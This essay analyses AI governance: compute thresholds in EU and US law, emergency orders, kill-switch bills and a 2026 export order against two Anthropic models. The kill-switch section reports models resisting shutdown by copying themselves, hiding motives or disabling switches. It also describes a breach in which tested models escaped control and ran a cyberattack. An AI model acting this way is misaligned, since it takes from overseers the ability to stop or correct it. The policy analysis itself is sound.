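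The look-back period also creates a delay. A new company spending $500 million a month would take 20 months to reach $10 billion, and it could train several frontier models in that time.

California also has a tier for large developers, but bases it on annual revenue above $500 million rather than on spending. Revenue is simpler to check, though this test also misses a rich company without products.

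### How the EU threshold has worked

The EU has the longest experience with a compute threshold that carries continuing duties. The EU AI Act, as published on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and can try to show that its model is an exception.

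According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, despite its low compute, partly because of the specific kinds of data it takes in and produces. None of the US proposals with a threshold of 10^26 gives officials a similar way to cover an individual model below the threshold, although the Energy Department could propose a new definition under S. 2938.

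The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Developers above the threshold have to address weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

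The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. Some covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

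The AI Office also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. That duty applies to general-purpose models both above and below the 10^25 threshold, so much of the first enforcement did not depend on the threshold. It is too early to say whether being above it has made any model safer.

The threshold has been slow to change, even though the Commission can amend it without a new law. To do so, it must adopt a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the European Parliament or the member governments can block. In February 2026 a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments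 had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. In September, Ansari still listed the threshold at 10^25. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, recommend raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly.

This is a bad sign for the US bills that rely on an official to keep the threshold current. The Commission had the legal power to change its threshold, a clear instruction to keep it in line with the state of the art, and outside support for a change. Raising the threshold would release some companies from their duties and invite criticism from people worried about safety, while leaving it alone mainly means more work for the AI Office. Caputo asked in 2025 how the office would divide its scarce resources among so many models, and a low threshold makes that problem worse every year.

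There is less experience to draw on in California. The first public dispute under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation. The two sides disagreed about what the framework meant, not about the model's compute. The exact number of operations matters little once a company is clearly above the threshold.

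### How many models are above each line

In June 2025 Epoch AI counted more than 30 publicly announced models it believed were above 10^25 FLOP. By April 2026 Bertuzzi was reporting that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the following months. The total is therefore probably well above Epoch's count, although nobody outside the companies can give an exact figure.

Counts above 10^26 are much less certain. Epoch estimated about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, released in July 2025, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter and token counts of their leading models. Outsiders infer the compute from data center sizes, release timing and executives' remarks. A company with 100,000 chips can reach 10^26 in a month, so it would be surprising if most flagship models released in late 2026 were below it.

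The number of frontier models also depends on what counts as one model. A developer may release fast, reasoning and coding versions of the same base model. Under the FRONTIER Act's running total, the compute from the original run counts toward each version, so one large run can produce several frontier models. Counting developers instead would give a smaller, steadier number and a better idea of how many companies a regulator would have to supervise.

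*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26 FLOP. These are 90% ranges based on past trends in investment and in how developers divide their compute among models, so a collapse in AI spending could make them far too high. Both counts are forecast to rise faster each year, so an agency that could oversee all the models above 10^26 FLOP in 2027 might have far too many to handle two years later.

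They also tested a threshold defined relative to the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that a law covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the record amount of compute would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The workload would be nearly constant, and officials would not have to keep revising the threshold. But no one else would know the threshold until the record holder disclosed its compute, and an older model could drop out of coverage because a competitor had trained a bigger one, even though the older model was still just as dangerous.

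## How well training compute predicts danger

A compute threshold that covers a manageable number of models is useful only if those models include the dangerous ones. Most later defenders of compute thresholds build on the argument in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). Heim and Koessler think compute is good enough to identify models for closer scrutiny but too crude to determine what their developers must then do.

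### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler link training compute to danger through a model's capabilities. More compute lowers a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text, and models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks such as programming. More capable models are more dangerous if someone misuses them or if they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and more people come to depend on them.

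The link between compute and loss is the best established. According to scaling laws, loss falls by a fairly steady percentage each time a developer multiplies compute by ten, provided the model and its training data grow together. Companies trust these laws enough to plan very expensive training runs around them. The link between loss and practical ability is looser, because a model can improve smoothly on average and still acquire a particular skill suddenly. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse. The link between ability and danger is the loosest, because danger also depends on who wants to attack and how well everyone else is defended.

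Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how far training compute explains ability in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, with its training compute, release date and developer. Ten times more compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, so a model that scored 50% would be expected to score 69%. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model from the beginning of the period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best from the end.

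Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32% of the differences in scores. Both results can be right. A model trained with a thousand times more compute than another is almost certainly more capable, but if two models used similar amounts, other factors determine which is better. Even within one company, after adjusting for compute and release date, the models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th.

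This is decent evidence for a threshold that separates the largest runs from ordinary ones, but poor evidence for treating a model at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP differently from one at 8 × 10^25. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size or training data, so the 88% depends on an outside estimate. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. A model needs these to be dangerous in most of the ways Congress worries about, but they do not make it dangerous by themselves.

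Compute also has practical advantages. A developer has to estimate it in advance to book the chips, and a cloud provider can check the estimate without seeing the model's code or data. It is also hard to cheat on, because with a given training method, a company that uses less compute gets a worse model, whereas it could make a model do badly on one particular test without losing much else. Finally, nearly all universities and startups fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations for now, because they can't afford a run that large.

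### Hooker's critique

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in which the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale.

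Hooker's most striking evidence was that small models were beating much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained the Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute. The example still supports Hooker, but the gap in compute is much smaller than the parameter counts suggest.

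Part of the essay is out of date. When Hooker wrote it, no model in use had reached 10^26, and she worried that thresholds might have no practical effect. Most flagship models are probably above that figure now. Her warning about inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it answers, has held up much better. She published the essay two months before OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model.

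Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked what thresholds are for. They accepted her finding that compute is a bad measure of risk, but defended it as an easy way to choose which models to examine. Hooker proposed a threshold based on an index of several measures, which would move each year to cover a fixed percentile of new models. That would keep up with the technology, but it would cover the same share of models each year regardless of how many were dangerous.

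### The falling cost of a given ability

Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so the compute needed for any given ability falls. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need

10^26 ÷ g^t

after *t* years. At a threefold yearly gain, that is less than 10^25 in a little over two years. A developer could then build today's 10^26 model without crossing any of the general thresholds in current laws and bills.

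Threefold is now near the low end of the estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of two to six times a year. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of ten times a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50 times.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after three years |
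| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | A common older assumption | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 10^23 |
| 50 times | High end of Epoch AI's range | 7 months | 8 × 10^20 |

A hundred leading chips from 2023 could perform 10^23 operations in about a month. At the top rate, a single chip could do it in just over three weeks.

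Projecting the top rate over three years gives only a rough estimate. These rates usually come from finding the model that used the least training compute to reach each level of ability and fitting a line to the results, often with only a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warned that a careless version of this method could produce a gain of 5^12, or more than 240 million times, in one year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* got its headline figure by weighting the levels of ability subjectively, and the median across levels was much lower, at 16× per year. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt to advanced AI development.

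The gains from better algorithms may also depend on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes. Developers replaced an older type of network with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and they balanced model size and data better. Both changes help more at larger scales. In one comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient than the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements work the same way, a small group with few chips would gain less from them than the averages suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the usual US threshold, so this is plausible but not established for frontier models.

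The gains for small models are large. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute any major developer had used to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in about two years.

The compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so models below a fixed threshold have abilities that models trained with more compute had first. Epoch AI's best guess is that an ability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP is available at 10^25 a year later. A government that examined the first model would have that year to learn what it could do and prepare for models that need less compute to do the same.

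### Post-training, inference and tools

Some kinds of training add far more ability than others for the same amount of compute. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining, the initial run on huge amounts of text, made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Then developers began training models to reason. In Epoch AI's example, the extra training for OpenAI's o1 probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, yet o1 scored 77% on a set of PhD-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard math problems, compared with 50%. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer. Spending the extra training compute on more pretraining instead would hardly have changed the scores.

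OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, and Epoch AI wrote the article with members of Google DeepMind's policy staff, whose employer has an interest in how governments set thresholds. But OpenAI's later models fit the same pattern. In a September 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, its researchers explained that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. Even a bill that counts every operation, as the FRONTIER Act tries to, can therefore rank these two models in the wrong order. The researchers expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop in training compute.

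Inference compute causes a different problem, because a developer can add it after training. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a working attack on a piece of software in each independent attempt, 500 attempts give it a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts work well for hacking, because the model can run each attack and see whether it succeeds, but much less well for designing a pathogen, where checking each attempt would take weeks in a laboratory.

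*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concluded that models below a training threshold might become as powerful as models above it by using more compute to answer. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers once might need only 10^24 when it can make many attempts. But an old model soon stops improving with more thinking time, and a GPT-4-level model would probably waste most of a 100,000-fold increase.

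Adding inference to the threshold would be awkward because the total would depend on how people used the model. A customer could push a model over the threshold by running it for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a second, smaller threshold as one possible fix. Tools raise the same difficulty because they can make a model more capable without extra training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a model a much better programmer by giving it access to files and software.

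Ansari goes further and argues that inference, tools and compression together make it "empirically false" that training compute determines capability at the frontier. This is hard to reconcile with the 88% that Mertens and colleagues found for GPT-4.5. Their data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new, so compute probably explains less today. Even so, Ansari's evidence shows only that training compute is no longer enough to predict ability, not that it has stopped mattering.

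Ansari also assessed 20 ways regulators could monitor, verify or restrict deployed models, 15 of which rely on technology that large providers already use commercially. None was adequate against a capable government running the model on its own machines, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does.

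### Smaller models that learn from larger ones

DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. If the same result held for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the distilled copy would need only about 3 × 10^24. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, so that exact ratio is unlikely to hold for frontier models.

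Distillation is one of several ways around a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, also list fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of one and expanding a small model into a larger one. These methods all start from a model that somebody has already trained, so they spread an existing ability to more developers. This weakens a threshold more as a way to keep the ability scarce than as a way to notice when it first appears.

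### Biology models and the circumstances of release

General thresholds miss specialized models almost completely. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training it took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth of the usual US threshold. Later that year, researchers used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Those viruses cannot infect people, but the same approach could eventually produce viruses that can.

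Evo 2's developers tried to reduce the danger by leaving viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data. A biology model's training data is therefore a better guide to its risk than its training compute. Biden's executive order partly reflected this by setting a much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have been well above that threshold.

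Training compute also doesn't reflect how a developer releases a model. Publishing the weights lets anyone remove the safeguards, but the compute total stays the same. A model's danger also depends on conditions in the outside world. A model that can find flaws in hospital software becomes less dangerous once hospitals fix them, but more dangerous if a criminal group gets access first.

### What could replace compute as the trigger

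California's governor commissioned an expert report on frontier AI after vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) sorted possible triggers for regulation into four kinds, based on the developer, the model's cost, its abilities and its impact on society. They counted training compute as a kind of cost and advised against using it alone, though they thought it could work as a first filter. They also wanted officials to be able to change both the threshold and the measure it uses.

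SB 53, which the governor signed three months later, mostly fits that advice. But it assigns the heavier duties by revenue, a kind of generic company measure that the report had warned against. A test based on size can miss developers like DeepSeek and Anthropic, which built influential models while they were small by the standards of big business, and it can catch a huge retailer that is only experimenting with AI.

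A trigger based on **tested capability** is closest to what lawmakers care about. It would cover distilled models and models trained with new methods, and it would also cover gains from tools and thinking time if testers included what real users have. But officials can only apply it once there is a model to test. They would also have to test every model to find out which ones the law covered, work that a compute threshold is meant to save.

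The choice of test can determine which models a capability threshold covers. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on its general capability index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On its software engineering index, Fable had 167 and Astra 164. A threshold of 165 would have covered only Astra on the general index and only Fable on the software engineering index.

Ball would regulate the developer rather than each model. Developers update their models almost weekly, and some hope to build systems that never stop learning, so it is getting harder to say where one model ends and the next begins. Rules for the whole company would also cover its security, its research practices and the models it never releases. Officials would not have to decide whether a distilled version of a model counted as new if the same company had made both.

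The law would still need a way to choose the companies, and regulators would lose track of a model once someone else had downloaded the weights.

Spending is easier to audit than FLOP, and a limit based on total AI spending, like the FRONTIER Act's, includes the experiments and data that a count of one training run leaves out. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a fixed dollar limit allows larger runs over time. That helps startups but is bad for safety, because companies below the limit could build more capable models as compute gets cheaper and methods improve. Spending is also hard to compare between a company that rents chips and one, like Google, that designs its own.

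Another option is to measure **effective compute**, which is a model's training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its developer's methods. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with methods five times as efficient as a reference model's would count as 1.5 × 10^26. This accounts for algorithmic progress, and Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute. It is also much harder to measure, because the government would need to know the developer's most valuable trade secrets and estimate how much each one helped. Given the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found within single companies, a developer could argue for a very wide range of estimates.

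The most practical system would probably use compute or high spending to decide who must be tested, and the test results to decide what happens next. Officials would also need the power to include individual models below the threshold, as the European Commission can.

### A filter and a ceiling

The objections to using compute are much weaker against a threshold that triggers a closer look than against one that forbids training. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act use compute to decide what gets a closer look. Sanders and Casar's bill would use it to limit training during the initial pause and to decide what needs approval afterwards.

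If a filter covers a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork and perhaps pays for a test. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this point about rules that require companies to register their models, and says that rules restricting deployment, by contrast, need careful analysis of costs and benefits. A ceiling would stop anyone from building the same model, and the public would lose whatever good it would have done. Sanders and Casar's ceiling would cover Llama 3.1 405B, which has caused no known catastrophe since its release.

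Missing a dangerous model also matters more for a ceiling than for a filter. A filter that misses a cheap copy can still be largely effective if it caught the original. A ceiling is meant to keep the ability from existing at all, so one dangerous model built just below it can defeat the purpose. Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI and wants governments to keep the option of a ceiling, accepts in *The Closing Window* that they would have to lower it as methods improved. If methods became ten times more efficient each year, a ceiling of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 10^24 within two years to hold ability constant. A thousand chips from 2023 could reach that in a month, so the government would need to watch far smaller clusters. Barnett thinks that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably also require restricting research into better methods, which would be much more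 intrusive than limiting the size of training runs.

However, a ceiling would slow some of the progress that undermines it. If large runs make new methods more effective, banning those runs removes part of the benefit. Distillation would also be less of a threat, because developers could distill only from models that already existed. The tenfold estimate comes from years when companies could train ever larger models, so it may be too high under a ceiling, though nobody has tested by how much.

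Inference is a problem for both uses. A filter can miss a modest model that becomes dangerous when it runs for a long time. Under a ceiling, the same model would be legal to train and perhaps legal to run on thousands of chips. Barnett notes that if dangerous amounts of inference need that many chips, they would probably have to run in data centers the government was already monitoring. But a model that needed only a few chips could run almost anywhere.

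Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions based on compute alone, as long as the government could lift them if they proved unnecessary. A short pause with a clear way to end it might meet that condition, but an open-ended pause would not. The permanent ban in Sanders and Casar's bill depends on a system's abilities rather than its training compute, so better algorithms would not make it outdated. But officials would have to either judge whether a system would be superintelligent before anyone built it or wait until someone had built it.

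## Emergency orders against a single model

A government can stop one dangerous model without capping compute or judging AI in general, but it needs a way to decide whether that model is dangerous enough to stop immediately, and a way to correct a wrong decision. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models under export laws not written with AI models in mind. Six weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Section 8 of the bill sets out a procedure for emergency orders.

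### What the commerce secretary would have to find

Section 8, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The possible disaster has to be large: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, in a single incident. Data and other intangible property count, but a fall in a company's share price does not. The model must also contribute to the disaster in one of these ways:

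- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon,
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight,
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The word "imminent" limits the emergency power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a disaster that size. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a disaster that is years away. A model with some chance of helping a terrorist build a pathogen in 2030 arguably poses that risk today. The bill also sets no minimum probability, so two secretaries could disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is material. A court might apply the ordinary meaning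 of "imminent", but the sponsors could remove the doubt by requiring that the harm itself be close.

The power also applies only to models that meet the bill's compute threshold, so officials could not use it against a biology model like Evo 2 even if they learned that the model could design viruses that infect people.

### From a provisional order to a court

The secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the secretary must notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and to fix the problem. If the danger is too immediate for that, the secretary can act first, but must explain why in writing and promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem afterwards. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

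A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but federal contracting rules use it to mean information that supports a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. The secretary can also choose the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order would also review it.

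To keep the restrictions in place after that, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point.

If a developer receives a provisional order on day 0 and asks for a hearing on day 10, the decision is due by day 40 and the order expires on day 45. That leaves the secretary five days to issue a final order, which would run until about day 135. If the developer asks on day 1 instead, the decision is due by day 31 and the provisional order expires a week after the decision. The secretary can't issue a final order without first making a decision, so delays within the department would help the developer.

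Until a final order is issued, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. After the final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which has to set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, so an order can stand even if officials were wrong, as long as they were reasonable.

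If the secretary lets a provisional order expire without issuing a final one, no court examines the evidence for it. A secretary who wanted to punish a company could therefore take its newest model off the market for six weeks and then drop the matter. The bill prevents a second provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed, but six weeks matters a great deal when competitors release new models every few months. The sponsors could amend the bill to let the district court suspend a provisional order that had no reasonable basis. The order would stay in force while the judge considered it, so this change would do little to hinder the response to a real emergency.

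Congress would provide a partial check. The secretary must send every order and the reasons for it, including provisional orders, to four congressional committees within three days, and must report twice a year on the use of the power. The public would see less, because the bill requires the secretary to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

### What an order would cover

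Every order must describe the conduct that creates the risk, the conditions for lifting the restrictions and, if there is one, a fix that would make the model safe enough. The secretary can limit an order to particular customers, uses or means of access, or make it apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. The developer can ask the secretary at any time to lift the order, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. This is sensible because most problems with a model that runs on its developer's computers can probably be solved without switching it off for everyone.

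To stop a company from evading an order by renaming its model, the order also covers fine-tuned or compressed versions and any later model trained largely on the original's outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Section 8 would therefore be much weaker against a model with published weights, because anyone else who had already downloaded them could probably keep running the model.

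Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. The bill adds fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to ten years for willful violations.

### The kill-switch bills

An order to shut down a model is useful only if the company can carry it out. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Lieu and Moran, mainly addresses this problem. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off individual accounts or all users, and shut down the whole system. A supporter quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, pointed out that no current law guarantees that companies can do this.

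Building a working kill switch may be harder than drafting the bill. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* noted that an AI model could resist shutdown by copying itself elsewhere, hiding its motives or disabling the switch, and that researchers had already caught models trying all three. The switch therefore has to work from outside the systems the model can reach. Shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies depend on could also cause harm, so the bill requires the Department of Homeland Security to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model down or moving customers to an earlier version.

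The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown or a milder step only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which require no damage, are a model interfering with a shutdown, hiding its activity from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. The last kind could include fairly ordinary mistakes by an AI agent, so the bill's requirement that the response be proportionate is an important limit.

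The bill is poorly suited to weapons risks because it requires an incident before the secretary can act. If testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the secretary would still have to wait, whereas Section 8 would let the commerce secretary act on the test result.

Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count, which may exclude the Hugging Face breach. The sponsors probably wrote this exception without the breach in mind. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, but the text is dated July 13, and Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion on July 16, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the test ended when the models left the test environment. OpenAI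 could reply that the whole episode was part of a structured test.

Section 8 has no such exception. It covers internal use, and the models escaped control and carried out a cyberattack. But the breach did far less than $1 billion in damage, so the commerce secretary would have to show a foreseeable risk that the same models would cause far more. Trahan seems to think that is realistic. She told Nextgov/FCW (*Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026) that the attack could be the first in a series of escalating accidents.

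The two bills also protect companies differently. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and if the department doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The developer can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, without waiting for a second order. But the shutdown order has no expiry date, so it could last until the department or a court ended it. Defying an order carries a fine of up to $20 million a day, twice the figure in section 8, but no prison term.

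The AI Kill Switch Act also covers fewer companies. It applies only to a developer that offers its model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and only if the computing power used to develop the model would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. Section 8 has no revenue test, so it could stop a well-funded laboratory that had never sold anything. However, the AI Kill Switch Act would make a company preserve the model's weights and activity records after a shutdown, which investigators would need to work out what happened. Section 8 has no such requirement, but its sponsors could easily add one.

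### Kennedy's bill and Paul's objection

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a milder bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the US but let the company decide whether to use it, according to Anews, a Turkish news site. On September 16 he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects.

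Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the requirement could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that check prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee on superintelligent AI instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The next day Paul told Fox News reporters that senators should first hear from people in the industry and debate the rules, and that regulating all of it in a single day would be "crazy", according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Kennedy admitted to Fox News that his bill was imperfect, but said his Republican colleagues had "no appetite" for doing anything about AI.

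Paul had a point about procedure, since a requirement for a whole industry deserves a hearing. His example is weaker because a threshold like the ones in the House bill would exempt nearly all medical software, and where a program relies on a large company's model, that company could control the switch.

A company will usually want to shut down a model that is attacking the company's own systems, but it has less reason to hurry if the model is profitable and mostly endangers other people. Kennedy's bill would not change that incentive, though it would ensure that a shutdown switch existed if Congress later gave the government the power to order a shutdown.

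### A broader power in the 2024 model bill

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) was a complete draft law that the advocacy group offered to Congress that April. It combined permits for advanced AI with emergency powers for the president and the head of a new agency. Neil Chilson, writing in Reason, called these powers dictatorial and said the agency head could shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months without anyone else's approval.

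In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, the group's executive director, Green-Lowe (2024), replied that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. He did not dispute that they could apply to the whole industry. Two months is close to the 45 days of a provisional order under section 8, so the larger difference is in scope. An official using section 8 has to name a developer and a model and explain what that developer is doing wrong. An industry-wide order would not require officials to make that case about each company, although it might be the only useful response if several developers had the same dangerous flaw.

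### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Such a power has been used only once, against two closely related Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 has very strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5 is a version for general release that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon found what appeared to be a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the administration. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it was not acting simply as a competitor.

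At 5:21 pm on June 12, ten days after Trump signed an executive order that relied on voluntary reviews, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, Anthropic needed a license "until further notice" before it could provide either model abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

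The order covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government was recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw.

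Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, saying that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The letter lifted the license requirement for a list of organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, but left Fable 5 restricted.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman wrote that thorough safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he did not like the government "picking the customers".

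Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. These promises are general, and if the danger on June 12 was serious enough to justify cutting off foreign users worldwide from both models, the published terms don't explain what had removed it 18 days later.

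### The export-law basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for particular transactions. Export rules normally list the items that need a license, and the list applies to every seller. An is-informed letter can cover items that are not on the list, and the department can send one overnight, without proposing a rule or asking for comments.

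An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations also let the department require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

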